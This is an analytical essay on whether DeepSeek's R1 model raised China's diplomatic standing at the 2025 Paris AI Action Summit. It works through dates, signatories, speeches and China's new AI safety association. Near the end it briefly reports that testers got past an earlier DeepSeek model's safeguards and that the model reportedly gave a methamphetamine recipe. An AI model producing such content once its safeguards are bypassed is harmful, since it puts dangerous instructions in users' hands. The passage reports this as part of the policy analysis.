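# Did DeepSeek strengthen China's standing at the February 2025 Paris AI Action Summit?

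## DeepSeek's R1, the AI summits and what "standing" means

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that anyone could download and that solved mathematics and programming problems about as well as o1, then a leading product of the American company OpenAI. Three weeks later, on 10 and 11 February, France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in a series of meetings between governments on AI. China sent a vice premier and signed the summit's closing text, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet (the Paris declaration), which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. Observers disagree about whether R1 strengthened China's standing at the summit.

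Much of the disagreement comes from timing. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration, and Trump soon revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety. By the time delegates reached Paris, China had a famous AI company and the United States had a government with little interest in global AI rules, and either could account for China's prominence. An Associated Press analysis in the Macau Daily Times, *Trump's AI ambition and China's DeepSeek overshadow an AI summit in Paris* (2025), put both in its headline. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group gave the agency an explanation that doesn't depend on DeepSeek. He said Xi Jinping's choice of a more senior envoy than in 2023 was a sign that Xi wanted a bigger role in AI governance as Trump pulled back. France's plans for the summit, which predate R1 by months, could also explain China's prominence.

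### R1 and the market reaction

R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out its working, often at length, before it gives an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it. DeepSeek's engineers started with questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems with a single correct result and coding tasks with ready-made tests. The model attempted each question 16 times, and a program scored each attempt on whether the final answer was right and whether the working followed the required format. Training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. The model was given no examples of good reasoning at this stage, but its answers grew longer, it began to go back over its own steps, and its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This first version's writing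 was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training, some on worked examples, to produce R1.

The finished model performed close to o1's level. R1 scored 71.5 to o1's 75.7 on a test of graduate-level science questions, and 65.9 to o1's 63.4 on a programming test. DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from official reports, because access to o1 from mainland China was difficult.

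R1 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model writes. They can then run R1 on their own machines and modify it, without sending data to DeepSeek or asking its permission. A ministry or a start-up outside China could use R1 without depending on a Chinese supplier from day to day, which is part of why the release had a diplomatic side. By September 2025 users had downloaded R1 10.9 million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. DeepSeek did not publish its training data, so outsiders could not rebuild the model from scratch.

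R1's cost attracted as much comment as its performance. The figure of about $6 million that people quoted in January 2025 comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), on the base model underneath R1. DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which at an assumed rent of $2 an hour comes to $5.576 million. The same report states that this sum leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Pajot (2025), in *A “DeepSeek Moment”?*, a memo for the French think tank Ifri, added that it also leaves out payroll and the company's own data centres, and cited an outside estimate of $1.6 billion in investment. That estimate covers building a company that can train such a model, rather than a single final training run. The cost of turning the base model into R1, $294,000, became public only in September 2025, too late to affect opinion at the Paris summit.

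On 27 January, a week after R1's release, Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, lost 17% of its market value. The loss of almost $600 billion was the largest in one day for any American company, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*. Shares in the chip firm Broadcom fell by more than 19% and the American-listed shares of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by more than 15%, Fortune (2025) reported. According to Pajot, investors took R1 as a sign that China was catching up and that American firms' heavy spending might not pay off.

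Pajot considered R1 a clever optimisation of existing techniques and noted that the panic soon subsided. He thought the engineers' nationality unsettled Americans more than their skill did, since a cheap reasoning model released by American researchers around the same time went almost unnoticed. *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025), published by the London think tank Chatham House three days before the summit, describes a deeper shock. It argues that DeepSeek had upset assumptions about who gets to develop powerful AI and revived doubts about American limits on chip exports. These judgements are compatible, because a modest engineering step can change a reputation considerably, and reputation probably counts for more in diplomacy. It is less obvious that the Chinese state deserves the credit, since DeepSeek is a subsidiary of a hedge fund and Pajot described its ties to the authorities as unclear.

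### The summits before Paris

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The hosts capped attendance at 100 people, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), but the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* gives a figure of about 150. South Korea and Britain held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, partly online and partly in Seoul, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The Paris summit drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. France also replaced "safety" in the title with "action", by which it chiefly meant AI adoption and investment.

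R1 cannot explain that change of theme. Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson, in CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, reported after the Seoul meeting that French officials already planned to make safety only one of five topics. The larger guest list also suited France, which wanted to attract investors to its AI sector. China may well have been more comfortable at a bigger summit with less emphasis on safety, but France had chosen that format for its own reasons.

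China took part in the AI summits from the beginning. At Bletchley, its vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, shared the opening stage with the American commerce secretary. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) recounts how the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, defended the invitation against criticism from his predecessor Liz Truss, arguing that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. At the time, the best-known Chinese chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, still lagged behind ChatGPT, so China did not need a model as good as R1 to be invited.

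The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists China, the United States and Britain among 28 countries that, with the European Union, recognised the risks of advanced AI and resolved to support an "internationally inclusive" research network on its safety. The next day a smaller group agreed on a plan to test new models. The chair's statement on that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries and the EU but not China. The Japan Times (2023) reported that Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants and that Wu was missing from the group photograph, but that China's science ministry insisted Wu had attended a ministerial meeting that day.

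Much the same happened in Seoul, where the organisers invited China to the ministers' meeting on the second day but not to the leaders' session on the first. At the leaders' session, the same ten countries and the EU adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the founding text for a network of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that study and often test advanced models for risks. The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the official list of participants, includes China. But China is not among the 27 countries that joined the EU in the statement from the ministers' meeting, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by companies to publish and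 follow safety frameworks.

The network held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Individual Chinese experts joined some sessions, but China was not a member. It is unclear whether others kept China out or China chose to stay out. *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025), published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, relays several guesses observers made in private: that Chinese bureaucracy had moved too slowly to set up an institute, that the organisers wanted only like-minded partners, or that Chinese officials feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

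### The parts of standing

After Seoul, it would have been hard to give a yes-or-no answer on whether China had standing in AI diplomacy. Standing means a country's position among governments on AI, and it covers at least four things that can change independently.

| Part of standing | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much others talk about a country and take its AI industry seriously | Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American technology firms. |
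| Access | Whether others invite a country into the meetings and networks where they discuss AI rules and tests | Sunak invited China to Bletchley Park. |
| Agreement | Whether other governments sign the same texts or take the same positions as a country | China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration. |
| Influence | Whether a text, institution or policy came out differently because of what a country wanted | A summit host that struck out a clause because Beijing objected to it would be giving way to Chinese influence. |

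At Bletchley, China had only partial access despite its agreement. It signed the declaration on the first day but had no part in the testing plan on the second. Agreement does not imply influence either, because a government can sign a text that others wrote and that requires no concessions from it. Attention is an even weaker sign of influence. The British chair's summary of Bletchley mentions China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals that Beijing had published shortly before, but only in a list of initiatives that participants had brought up.

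The attention DeepSeek attracted could even have reduced access. While R1 was making headlines, several governments investigated or banned the DeepSeek app over privacy and security concerns. Days before the Paris summit, DigiChina expected opposition to Chinese participation in the safety meetings to persist, especially since DeepSeek's models had heightened the sense of competition. Anyone who argues that R1 strengthened China's standing therefore has to say which part, because another part may have suffered.

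### The causal test

Any claim about DeepSeek's effect depends on what would have happened in Paris without R1. China's conduct before the model's release on 20 January 2025 offers a fairly high baseline. Its government announced in 2017 that it would take an active part in global AI governance. At Bletchley, Wu defended the open release of AI models and the right of all nations to develop the technology, so the same arguments in Paris would not by themselves be evidence of R1's effect, though R1 may have made them easier to believe. In October 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described Chinese leaders as repeatedly praising Bletchley, and noted that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for AI safety measures.

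Even without R1, China would probably have sent a delegation to Paris, talked somewhat about safety and signed a non-binding text. An event is evidence that DeepSeek strengthened China's standing only if it departs from that baseline and Trump's and Macron's choices do not explain the departure equally well. This standard is demanding and probably undercounts effects that leave little trace, such as how seriously other delegates listened to Chinese speakers.

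Three kinds of evidence are relevant to the test. The official record of delegations, signatures and speeches is the most reliable evidence of what governments did, but it rarely includes their reasons. It can also be incomplete, as the confusion over Wu's second day at Bletchley showed.

The side events, including the launch of a Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes, are better evidence of what Chinese institutions wanted to convey. But the organisers picked the speakers and the message, so we can learn little from a full programme about whether foreign officials were persuaded. CSIS counted around 100 side events over about ten days, so it is easy to overrate any one of them.

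Only analysts directly address whether DeepSeek strengthened China's standing. Most of them, however, did not observe the negotiations and wrote while DeepSeek was still in the headlines, when it was the explanation most likely to come to mind. The DigiChina, Chatham House and Associated Press pieces all appeared between 6 and 10 February, before the summit ended.

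## The official record: whom China sent, who signed and what Vance said

### China's envoy

Some early reports named the wrong Chinese envoy. On 4 February, *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* (Rojas, 2025) listed Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang among the most prominent guests. On 7 February, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing would attend as President Xi Jinping's special representative, according to *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (Geopolitechs, 2025). Africanews still named Ding on 10 February, as the summit opened, but Zhang attended.

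Ding and Zhang were both vice premiers, but Ding ranked first among them and sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, the handful of men who lead the Communist Party. Zhang sat only on the larger Politburo. Lin gave no reason for sending Zhang rather than Ding, and none is known. Beijing may have changed its plans between 4 and 7 February, or the early reports may have been wrong. Zhang's job did suit the summit, which France had built around adoption and investment. Dang described him in *Chinese Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing to attend Paris AI summit* as a vice premier in charge of industrial policy.

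Either man would have outranked the leader of China's delegation at Bletchley, a vice minister of science and technology who did not have the title of special representative. This is the clearest change in China's own conduct between the two summits, but it is unclear when Beijing decided on it. The announcement came 18 days after R1's release, and the ministry did not say when it had chosen to send a vice premier. Lin described the trip as carrying out an agreement that Xi and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had reached in May 2024. If Beijing did replace Ding with Zhang, it lowered the rank of its envoy while DeepSeek was at its most famous, which would be a strange choice if it wanted to exploit the company's success.

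### Zhang's speech

Zhang spoke on 10 February. *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, summarises his speech without quoting it at length. Zhang offered to work with other countries on developing AI, keeping it secure and sharing its benefits. He recalled Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and called for AI that does good, closer cooperation on innovation, wider access and better global governance. He also invited developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month.

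A Chinese-language article by Shang, Dong and colleagues in the state-run Global Times, *中方派出高级别代表团,DeepSeek让同行看到新希望,巴黎AI峰会热议“中国成功”*, also reports an invitation to the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main annual AI event. Neither account reports Zhang mentioning DeepSeek. Both are summaries, so he may have mentioned it in passing, but that seems unlikely. The Global Times put DeepSeek in the headline and quoted several foreign executives praising the company, so it would probably have reported similar praise from a vice premier.

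A Chinese official could have said almost everything in Zhang's speech a year earlier. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, summarized it as a wish to help set global AI rules, an ambition China had stated long before R1. Zhang, China's most senior representative, did not openly use R1 to support his government's claims. He may have judged that foreign delegates needed no reminder of DeepSeek, or that a private company's product had no place in a speech on behalf of Xi. His silence doesn't show that the model was irrelevant to his reception.

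Zhang also met Macron that day. Xinhua reported that Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative, affirmed France's "strategic autonomy" and said France was willing to strengthen dialogue with China. The meeting is evidence of high-level access, although Macron, as host, would probably have received Xi's personal envoy anyway.

### What the declaration asks of its signatories

The summit's closing text is short. Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version that the French president's office published on 11 February, has six priorities. The signatories want to:

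- make AI more accessible, so as to reduce digital divides;
- keep AI open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy;
- help innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration;
- encourage uses of AI that are good for work and labour markets;
- make AI sustainable for people and the planet;
- coordinate international governance.

There were few concrete measures. Nine founding countries, not including China, launched a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and recognised a need for a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but made no new safety commitments.

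The text contains no deadlines, inspections or penalties, and a footnote limits it to civil uses of AI. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), a notice about the vote in which EU governments approved the text, classes it as a non-binding instrument ("NBI"). China could sign without changing any law or giving any outsider access to a Chinese model. Even the reference to AI that is "human rights based", perhaps the least comfortable phrase for Beijing, could not be enforced.

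### Counting the signatories

News reports disagree about how many signed, partly because the Élysée published more than one list. The first, attached to the English text of 11 February, has 73 numbered lines. Fifty-eight name countries, but Estonia appears twice, so there are 57 different states. The other 15 lines name organisations, including the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face. Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the French version, has a corrected list. It names Estonia once, adds Cambodia and removes every organisation except the European Union and the African Union Commission, leaving 60 signatories, 58 of them countries. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) has the same 60 names.

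So 58 and 60 are both right, depending on whether you count the two unions. South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) also gives 58, but together with 15 institutions, so its figure must come from the first list with Estonia counted twice.

The higher numbers are harder to trace. CSIS gives 61 "countries and regional blocs", and Shang and colleagues cite the news agency AFP for 61 signatories. TechCentral.ie's *More than 60 countries sign AI declaration at Paris summit* (2025) gives the same number, but as 61 countries. Climate Action counted 63 signatories, made up of 61 countries and the two unions, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* has 64, including the unions. Late additions probably explain some of the differences, since Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital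 divides* reported 60 signatories "so far". Some reporters may also have confused countries with signatories. The differences hardly matter here, because China is on both official lists and the United States and the United Kingdom are on neither.

China had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 but was missing from the later Seoul ministerial statement, so signing in Paris was a return to what it had done before. The Associated Press called China's signature "a surprise move", citing long-standing criticism of its human rights record, but this seems to overstate the surprise.

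### Why Britain and the United States declined

The British government explained its decision in a statement to the Financial Times, quoted by CSIS. A spokesperson said that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Reuters that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. British officials also denied following the American lead, according to Shang and colleagues.

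The United States gave no immediate explanation for not signing the declaration, Reuters reported, and the available reasons are second-hand. CSIS wrote that American officials reportedly objected to the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit the Trump administration's general outlook and would have applied even if DeepSeek had not released a good model in January.

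Neither set of reasons mentions China. Britain complained that the declaration included too little on national security, which could in principle cover worries about Chinese AI, but the spokesperson did not link the complaint to any country. China's signature probably did not deter either government, since both had signed alongside China at Bletchley, albeit under different leaders. South Asia Times wrote that the refusal was "being seen as a message to China" after DeepSeek's success, but its report is too weak to outweigh the stated reasons, because it named nobody who held that view and mistakenly said that the "US and China" had refused to sign.

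The refusals still affected how China looked. If all three governments had signed, few people would have remarked on China's name in a list of 58. Because the United States did not sign, China could appear as the major AI power that was willing to cooperate, without having to concede anything or persuade anyone.

### Vance's speech

US Vice President JD Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on 11 February. Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has the full transcript. Vance opened by saying that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He then promised that the Trump administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide, resist excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias and protect American workers.

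The laws Vance criticised by name were European. He said the Digital Services Act, the EU law on how online platforms handle content, made American companies police "so-called misinformation". He said the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and that some had blocked European users as a result. He also warned foreign governments that the United States would not accept them "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

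Vance later accused "hostile foreign adversaries", whom he did not name, of using AI to rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries and spread propaganda, and that his government would block such efforts and protect American chips. He told the other countries in the room that partnering with such regimes "never pays off in the long-term", and cited cheap, subsidised exports "from CCTV to 5G equipment". A country that bought them, he said, was chaining itself to a master who wanted to seize its information infrastructure. He ended the passage with an old Silicon Valley saying that people who aren't paying for the product are the product.

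Vance did not name China or DeepSeek, and Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* (2025) also noted that he did not refer to the company. CSIS took the warning as a hint at China, which is surely right, since American officials had spent years urging allies not to buy Chinese surveillance cameras and 5G networks. He may also have meant DeepSeek, but that is much less certain. The line about free products fits a chatbot that anyone could use at no charge, and many listeners would have had a Chinese AI model in mind that week. But both of Vance's examples were hardware, and the complaint was older than R1.

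If Vance did have DeepSeek in mind, the passage would be evidence that Washington was paying attention to the company and trying to limit China's access by persuading other governments not to work with China. The passage took up less than two minutes of a 15-minute speech, though he spent even less time on the two European laws. If Washington had seen DeepSeek's diplomatic effect as its main problem in Paris, one might expect Vance to have spent longer on it, or at least to have named the company.

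### What the dates leave for DeepSeek

Much of what China did in Paris goes back to a joint declaration on AI that China and France issued in May 2024, during Xi's state visit to France. Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024) reported that China was willing to take part in France's 2025 summit and in "related preparatory work". In return, China invited France to a high-level meeting at the World AI Conference. In December 2025, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2025) published a further joint declaration that cites the 2024 one as one of its foundations.

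The official dates run as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2024 | France and China release their joint declaration on AI. |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1. |
| 5 February | The Council of the European Union opens a vote on the Paris declaration. |
| 6 February | The vote closes with all delegations in favour. |
| 7 February | The Council circulates the text with a small change to its title, and Beijing announces Zhang. |
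| 10 February | Zhang speaks and meets Macron. |
| 11 February | Vance speaks, and the Élysée publishes the declaration. |

China's attendance cannot be an effect of R1, because China had agreed to attend more than eight months before the model came out. Much of the declaration's language also has a precedent in the French-Chinese text. Xinhua's *China, France to enhance global governance cooperation on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the two governments favoured inclusive dialogue, safe and reliable AI, and international governance that built on work at the United Nations. Global Times mentioned a further aim of bridging the digital divide among developing countries. The Paris declaration contained positions that China held, but China had shared them with France since May 2024.

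EU governments had the text by 5 February, 16 days after R1's release and only nine days after Nvidia's shares fell. A late change to the wording in that interval is possible. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the version circulated on 7 February, already contains the two passages that most obviously suit China. One commits the signatories to solutions "focusing on open AI models", provided these comply with national rules. The other lists the 2025 World AI Conference among the next milestones in AI diplomacy.

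Both passages can be explained without DeepSeek. France had reason to favour open models because Mistral, its leading AI start-up, released them. Africanews observed before the summit that DeepSeek's rise aligned Chinese and French interests. The mention of the Shanghai conference follows naturally from the invitation of May 2024. The best test would be a draft from before 20 January. If it lacked the phrase about open models, the case for DeepSeek's influence would be considerably stronger.

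The declaration's text barely changed after 7 February. The published version fills a blank with "over 100 countries" and adds two footnotes, one naming the founders of the public interest platform and the other linking the planned dialogues to an existing UN process. Only one sentence changed substantially. It had said that participants "worked towards a mapping" of AI governance, and it now only notes discussions in international forums. Beijing may have welcomed the UN footnote, but none of the documents shows who asked for it, and none of the edits concerns open models or Chinese technology. By then the EU had already voted to endorse the declaration, and its 27 members make up nearly half of the 58 countries that signed. Zhang's speech and the talk about DeepSeek in the corridors came too late to win their support.

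R1 could more plausibly have affected the choice of a vice premier than any other decision the Chinese government made. Beijing announced the choice after R1's release, and when Lin explained it he called China "a major AI power," a description that foreign reporters were readier to accept in February than in December. But Lin's stated reason was the 2024 agreement, and Trump's return to office gave Xi another motive at exactly the same time, so the timing can't distinguish R1's effect from that of Trump's return.

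DeepSeek appears to have affected whom France invited. By 4 February the Élysée had confirmed "talks" about hosting the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, whom few people outside China had heard of a month earlier. Shang and colleagues reported that Liang was invited but did not attend. The invitation went to a businessman rather than the Chinese state, so it counts as access for China only in a loose sense.

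Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who attended the summit, told Liu (2025), in *巴黎AI峰会与会中国专家接受《环球时报》专访*, that the official agenda for the first day's three main events did not mention DeepSeek, but that it was the main subject of informal conversation. She said that experts from the United States, India, the Middle East and Africa brought it up with her unprompted, and that some of her American friends told her they had just lived through a "DeepSeek week". She was speaking to a state-run newspaper with an interest in the story, and people may well raise a Chinese model more often with a Chinese colleague.

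## The Chinese side events: a new safety association and the case for open models

On 11 February, the day of Vance's speech, eight Chinese universities and research institutes launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and presented it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. It was China's only new institution in Paris, and it did not come from Zhang Guoqing's delegation. On 10 February, Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, had debated the safety of open models with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

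### A network without visible staff

Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #19*, sorted CnAISDA's founders into three groups:

- universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences;
- state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
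- government-affiliated think tanks: the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT).

Tsinghua is the centre of the network. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, noted that CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its best-known figures are also based there, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu, who also works at Tsinghua, became CnAISDA's main public advocate, although she does not appear on its website.

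CnAISDA mostly represents China in talks with foreign institutes. It does not test models itself, which is the British institute's main work. The UK government set up its institute with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff, and its researchers check, for example, whether a model could help a novice launch a cyberattack. In April 2026 they found that Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, could exploit security weaknesses, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Singer and colleagues found no dedicated staff, research teams or budget at CnAISDA, and its website was only in English. Geopolitechs, whose author attended several of the Paris side events, called CnAISDA a loose network with no secretariat.

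Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so this structure alone isn't a sign of weakness. Some of CnAISDA's members test models, but they do so under their own names. CAICT was still doing this in 2026, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

CnAISDA's tie to the Chinese government is unclear. Fu said that it had government support, but Concordia AI, covering the first three months of 2025, noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025) reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, later confirmed the support. Singer and colleagues thought CnAISDA's structure as a network spared the government from choosing between rival institutions. Geopolitechs took the structure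 as a sign that the government had not yet decided what it wanted.

### The launch and its six proposals

The organisers described the launch in *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. They counted more than 60 experts, 150 registrations and 140,000 online viewers. The foreign speakers were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation. The organisers also listed several foreign universities and think tanks among the participants, but no foreign safety institute.

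DeepSeek comes up once in their account, when Yao cited the company as an example of how fast AI was advancing and how cheap large models had become, then turned to the risks and the need for cooperation. When Xue explained why China had founded the association, he referred to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and the French-Chinese declaration of 2024. Cass-Beggs said that managing extreme risks, such as losing control of advanced AI, depends on coordination among the major countries that have the technology. R1 helped this argument by making it harder to deny that China was one of them.

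CnAISDA also circulated a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reprinted in English and Chinese. It proposed:

- a global safety framework with the United Nations at its centre and an active role for the safety institutes;
- joint efforts against disinformation and against the use of AI by terrorists and organised criminals;
- scientific agreement on risks and red lines, with early-warning thresholds for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks;
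- more sharing of information on safety standards, regulation and research;
- international research networks and expert panels to identify and assess risks;
- help for developing countries with infrastructure, testing and governance.

An early-warning threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which someone should act before a model does harm. The initiative does not specify any thresholds, who would test models against them, or what would happen when a model crossed one. The Chinese version omits the word "thresholds" and calls only for early warnings about such systems. Even so, a group with Beijing's support was discussing existential risk at a summit whose final declaration made no new safety commitments.

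A more awkward demand in the first proposal is that the international community should be able to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". This would be very hard with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### Plans that predate R1

Chinese researchers had been discussing a safety institute for at least seven months before DeepSeek released R1. In June 2024, at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing, Tegmark raised the subject on a panel and several Chinese speakers responded enthusiastically. In July, the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for the next five years, called for a system of AI safety supervision and regulation. Singer and colleagues reported that some observers took this as a sign of interest from the top leadership, though it didn't necessarily mean an institute.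 Rumours of a Chinese institute spread over the following months, and groups in Beijing and Shanghai appeared to be competing for the role.

The best evidence is a slide from a September 2024 speech at the United Nations, in which Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. DigiChina later translated CnAISDA's Chinese name in exactly those words. Someone had therefore settled on the name, and apparently on a network rather than a single agency, four months before R1 came out.

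The network had still not been announced in November, when the safety institutes met in San Francisco without China as a member. That meeting gave Chinese researchers a practical reason to finish setting up the network, since a country with no institute had nothing to enrol. By 6 February, the official list of side events in Paris included the launch and described it as the launch of China's equivalent institute.

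DeepSeek cannot have caused the plan for CnAISDA. R1 could have encouraged officials to approve the launch after months of delay, but nobody involved has said so, and Paris was an obvious occasion anyway, since Britain and the United States had announced their own institutes at the Bletchley Park summit. R1 probably did more to increase the audience than to prompt the launch. It may even have made the association's work harder in China, where, according to Singer and colleagues, the policy debate after R1 centred on using AI for economic growth.

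### Whether foreign institutes work with CnAISDA

CnAISDA has since regularly hosted international discussions. In July 2025 it ran the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. AI Frontiers reported that CnAISDA's panels there were well attended and introduced many listeners to technical subjects such as verification. But it concluded that CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action.

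A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue at the same conference on testing advanced models and recognising one another's safety standards. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from the same Tsinghua institute, reports more than 70 participants. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies. The dialogue gave CnAISDA access to foreign experts and officials, although they had come to China's own conference. The organisers named no foreign safety institute as a partner and mentioned no joint test or signed agreement.

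China also hasn't joined the institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members as in November 2024. They had just finished their first joint guidance on how to evaluate models. If R1 had made China too important to leave out, one would expect China to be on that list. But India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, isn't on it either, so the network may have stopped growing.

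Other institutes have made the kind of agreement CnAISDA lacks. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to share information on advanced models and research findings, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Britain also held an AI dialogue with China that month, but foreign ministry officials chaired it on both sides, as MLex reported in *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Foreign bodies have also dealt directly with individual Chinese institutions, as Singapore did when it worked with BAAI on red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

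American policy is an obstacle that CnAISDA can do little about. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. The listing still allows conversation, but AI Frontiers expected it to discourage contact. Geopolitechs reported a view in the Chinese delegation that the Biden administration had built the network of AI safety institutes partly to keep China out, and did not expect Trump to change course much.

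At least the label has caught on. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of extinction from AI, described CnAISDA as China's own safety institute in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. The paper also dated CnAISDA's founding to June 2025, four months too late, so the recognition may be superficial.

### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

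Fu and Bengio met at a forum that the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, held alongside the summit. Bengio had led the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of AI risks by 96 experts. Fu thanked him for the "very, very long" document and said she had not finished the roughly 400-page Chinese translation, according to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*.

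Fu argued that openness makes AI safer because more people can look for a model's faults, which helps developers find and fix them sooner. By contrast, she said, the large American companies' lack of transparency "makes people nervous". In an opinion piece written after the panel, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she acknowledged that open source carries risks but wrote that it fits a Chinese belief in developing AI for people's benefit. China Daily (2025) also reported the argument that open source lets the technology evolve faster.

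Bengio objected that criminals can use an open model too. He conceded that, "from a safety point of view", it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT, whose code OpenAI keeps private, but he did not conclude that open release was safer overall.

Both could be right, because finding a weakness and preventing its misuse are separate problems. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once. DeepSeek can publish a better version of R1, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, described how testers easily got around the safeguards of an earlier DeepSeek model, which reportedly supplied a recipe for methamphetamine. Outsiders found the fault, as Fu would expect, but anyone with a copy could keep exploiting it. Fu's case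 is also weaker for R1 than for fully open software, since DeepSeek did not release the training data.

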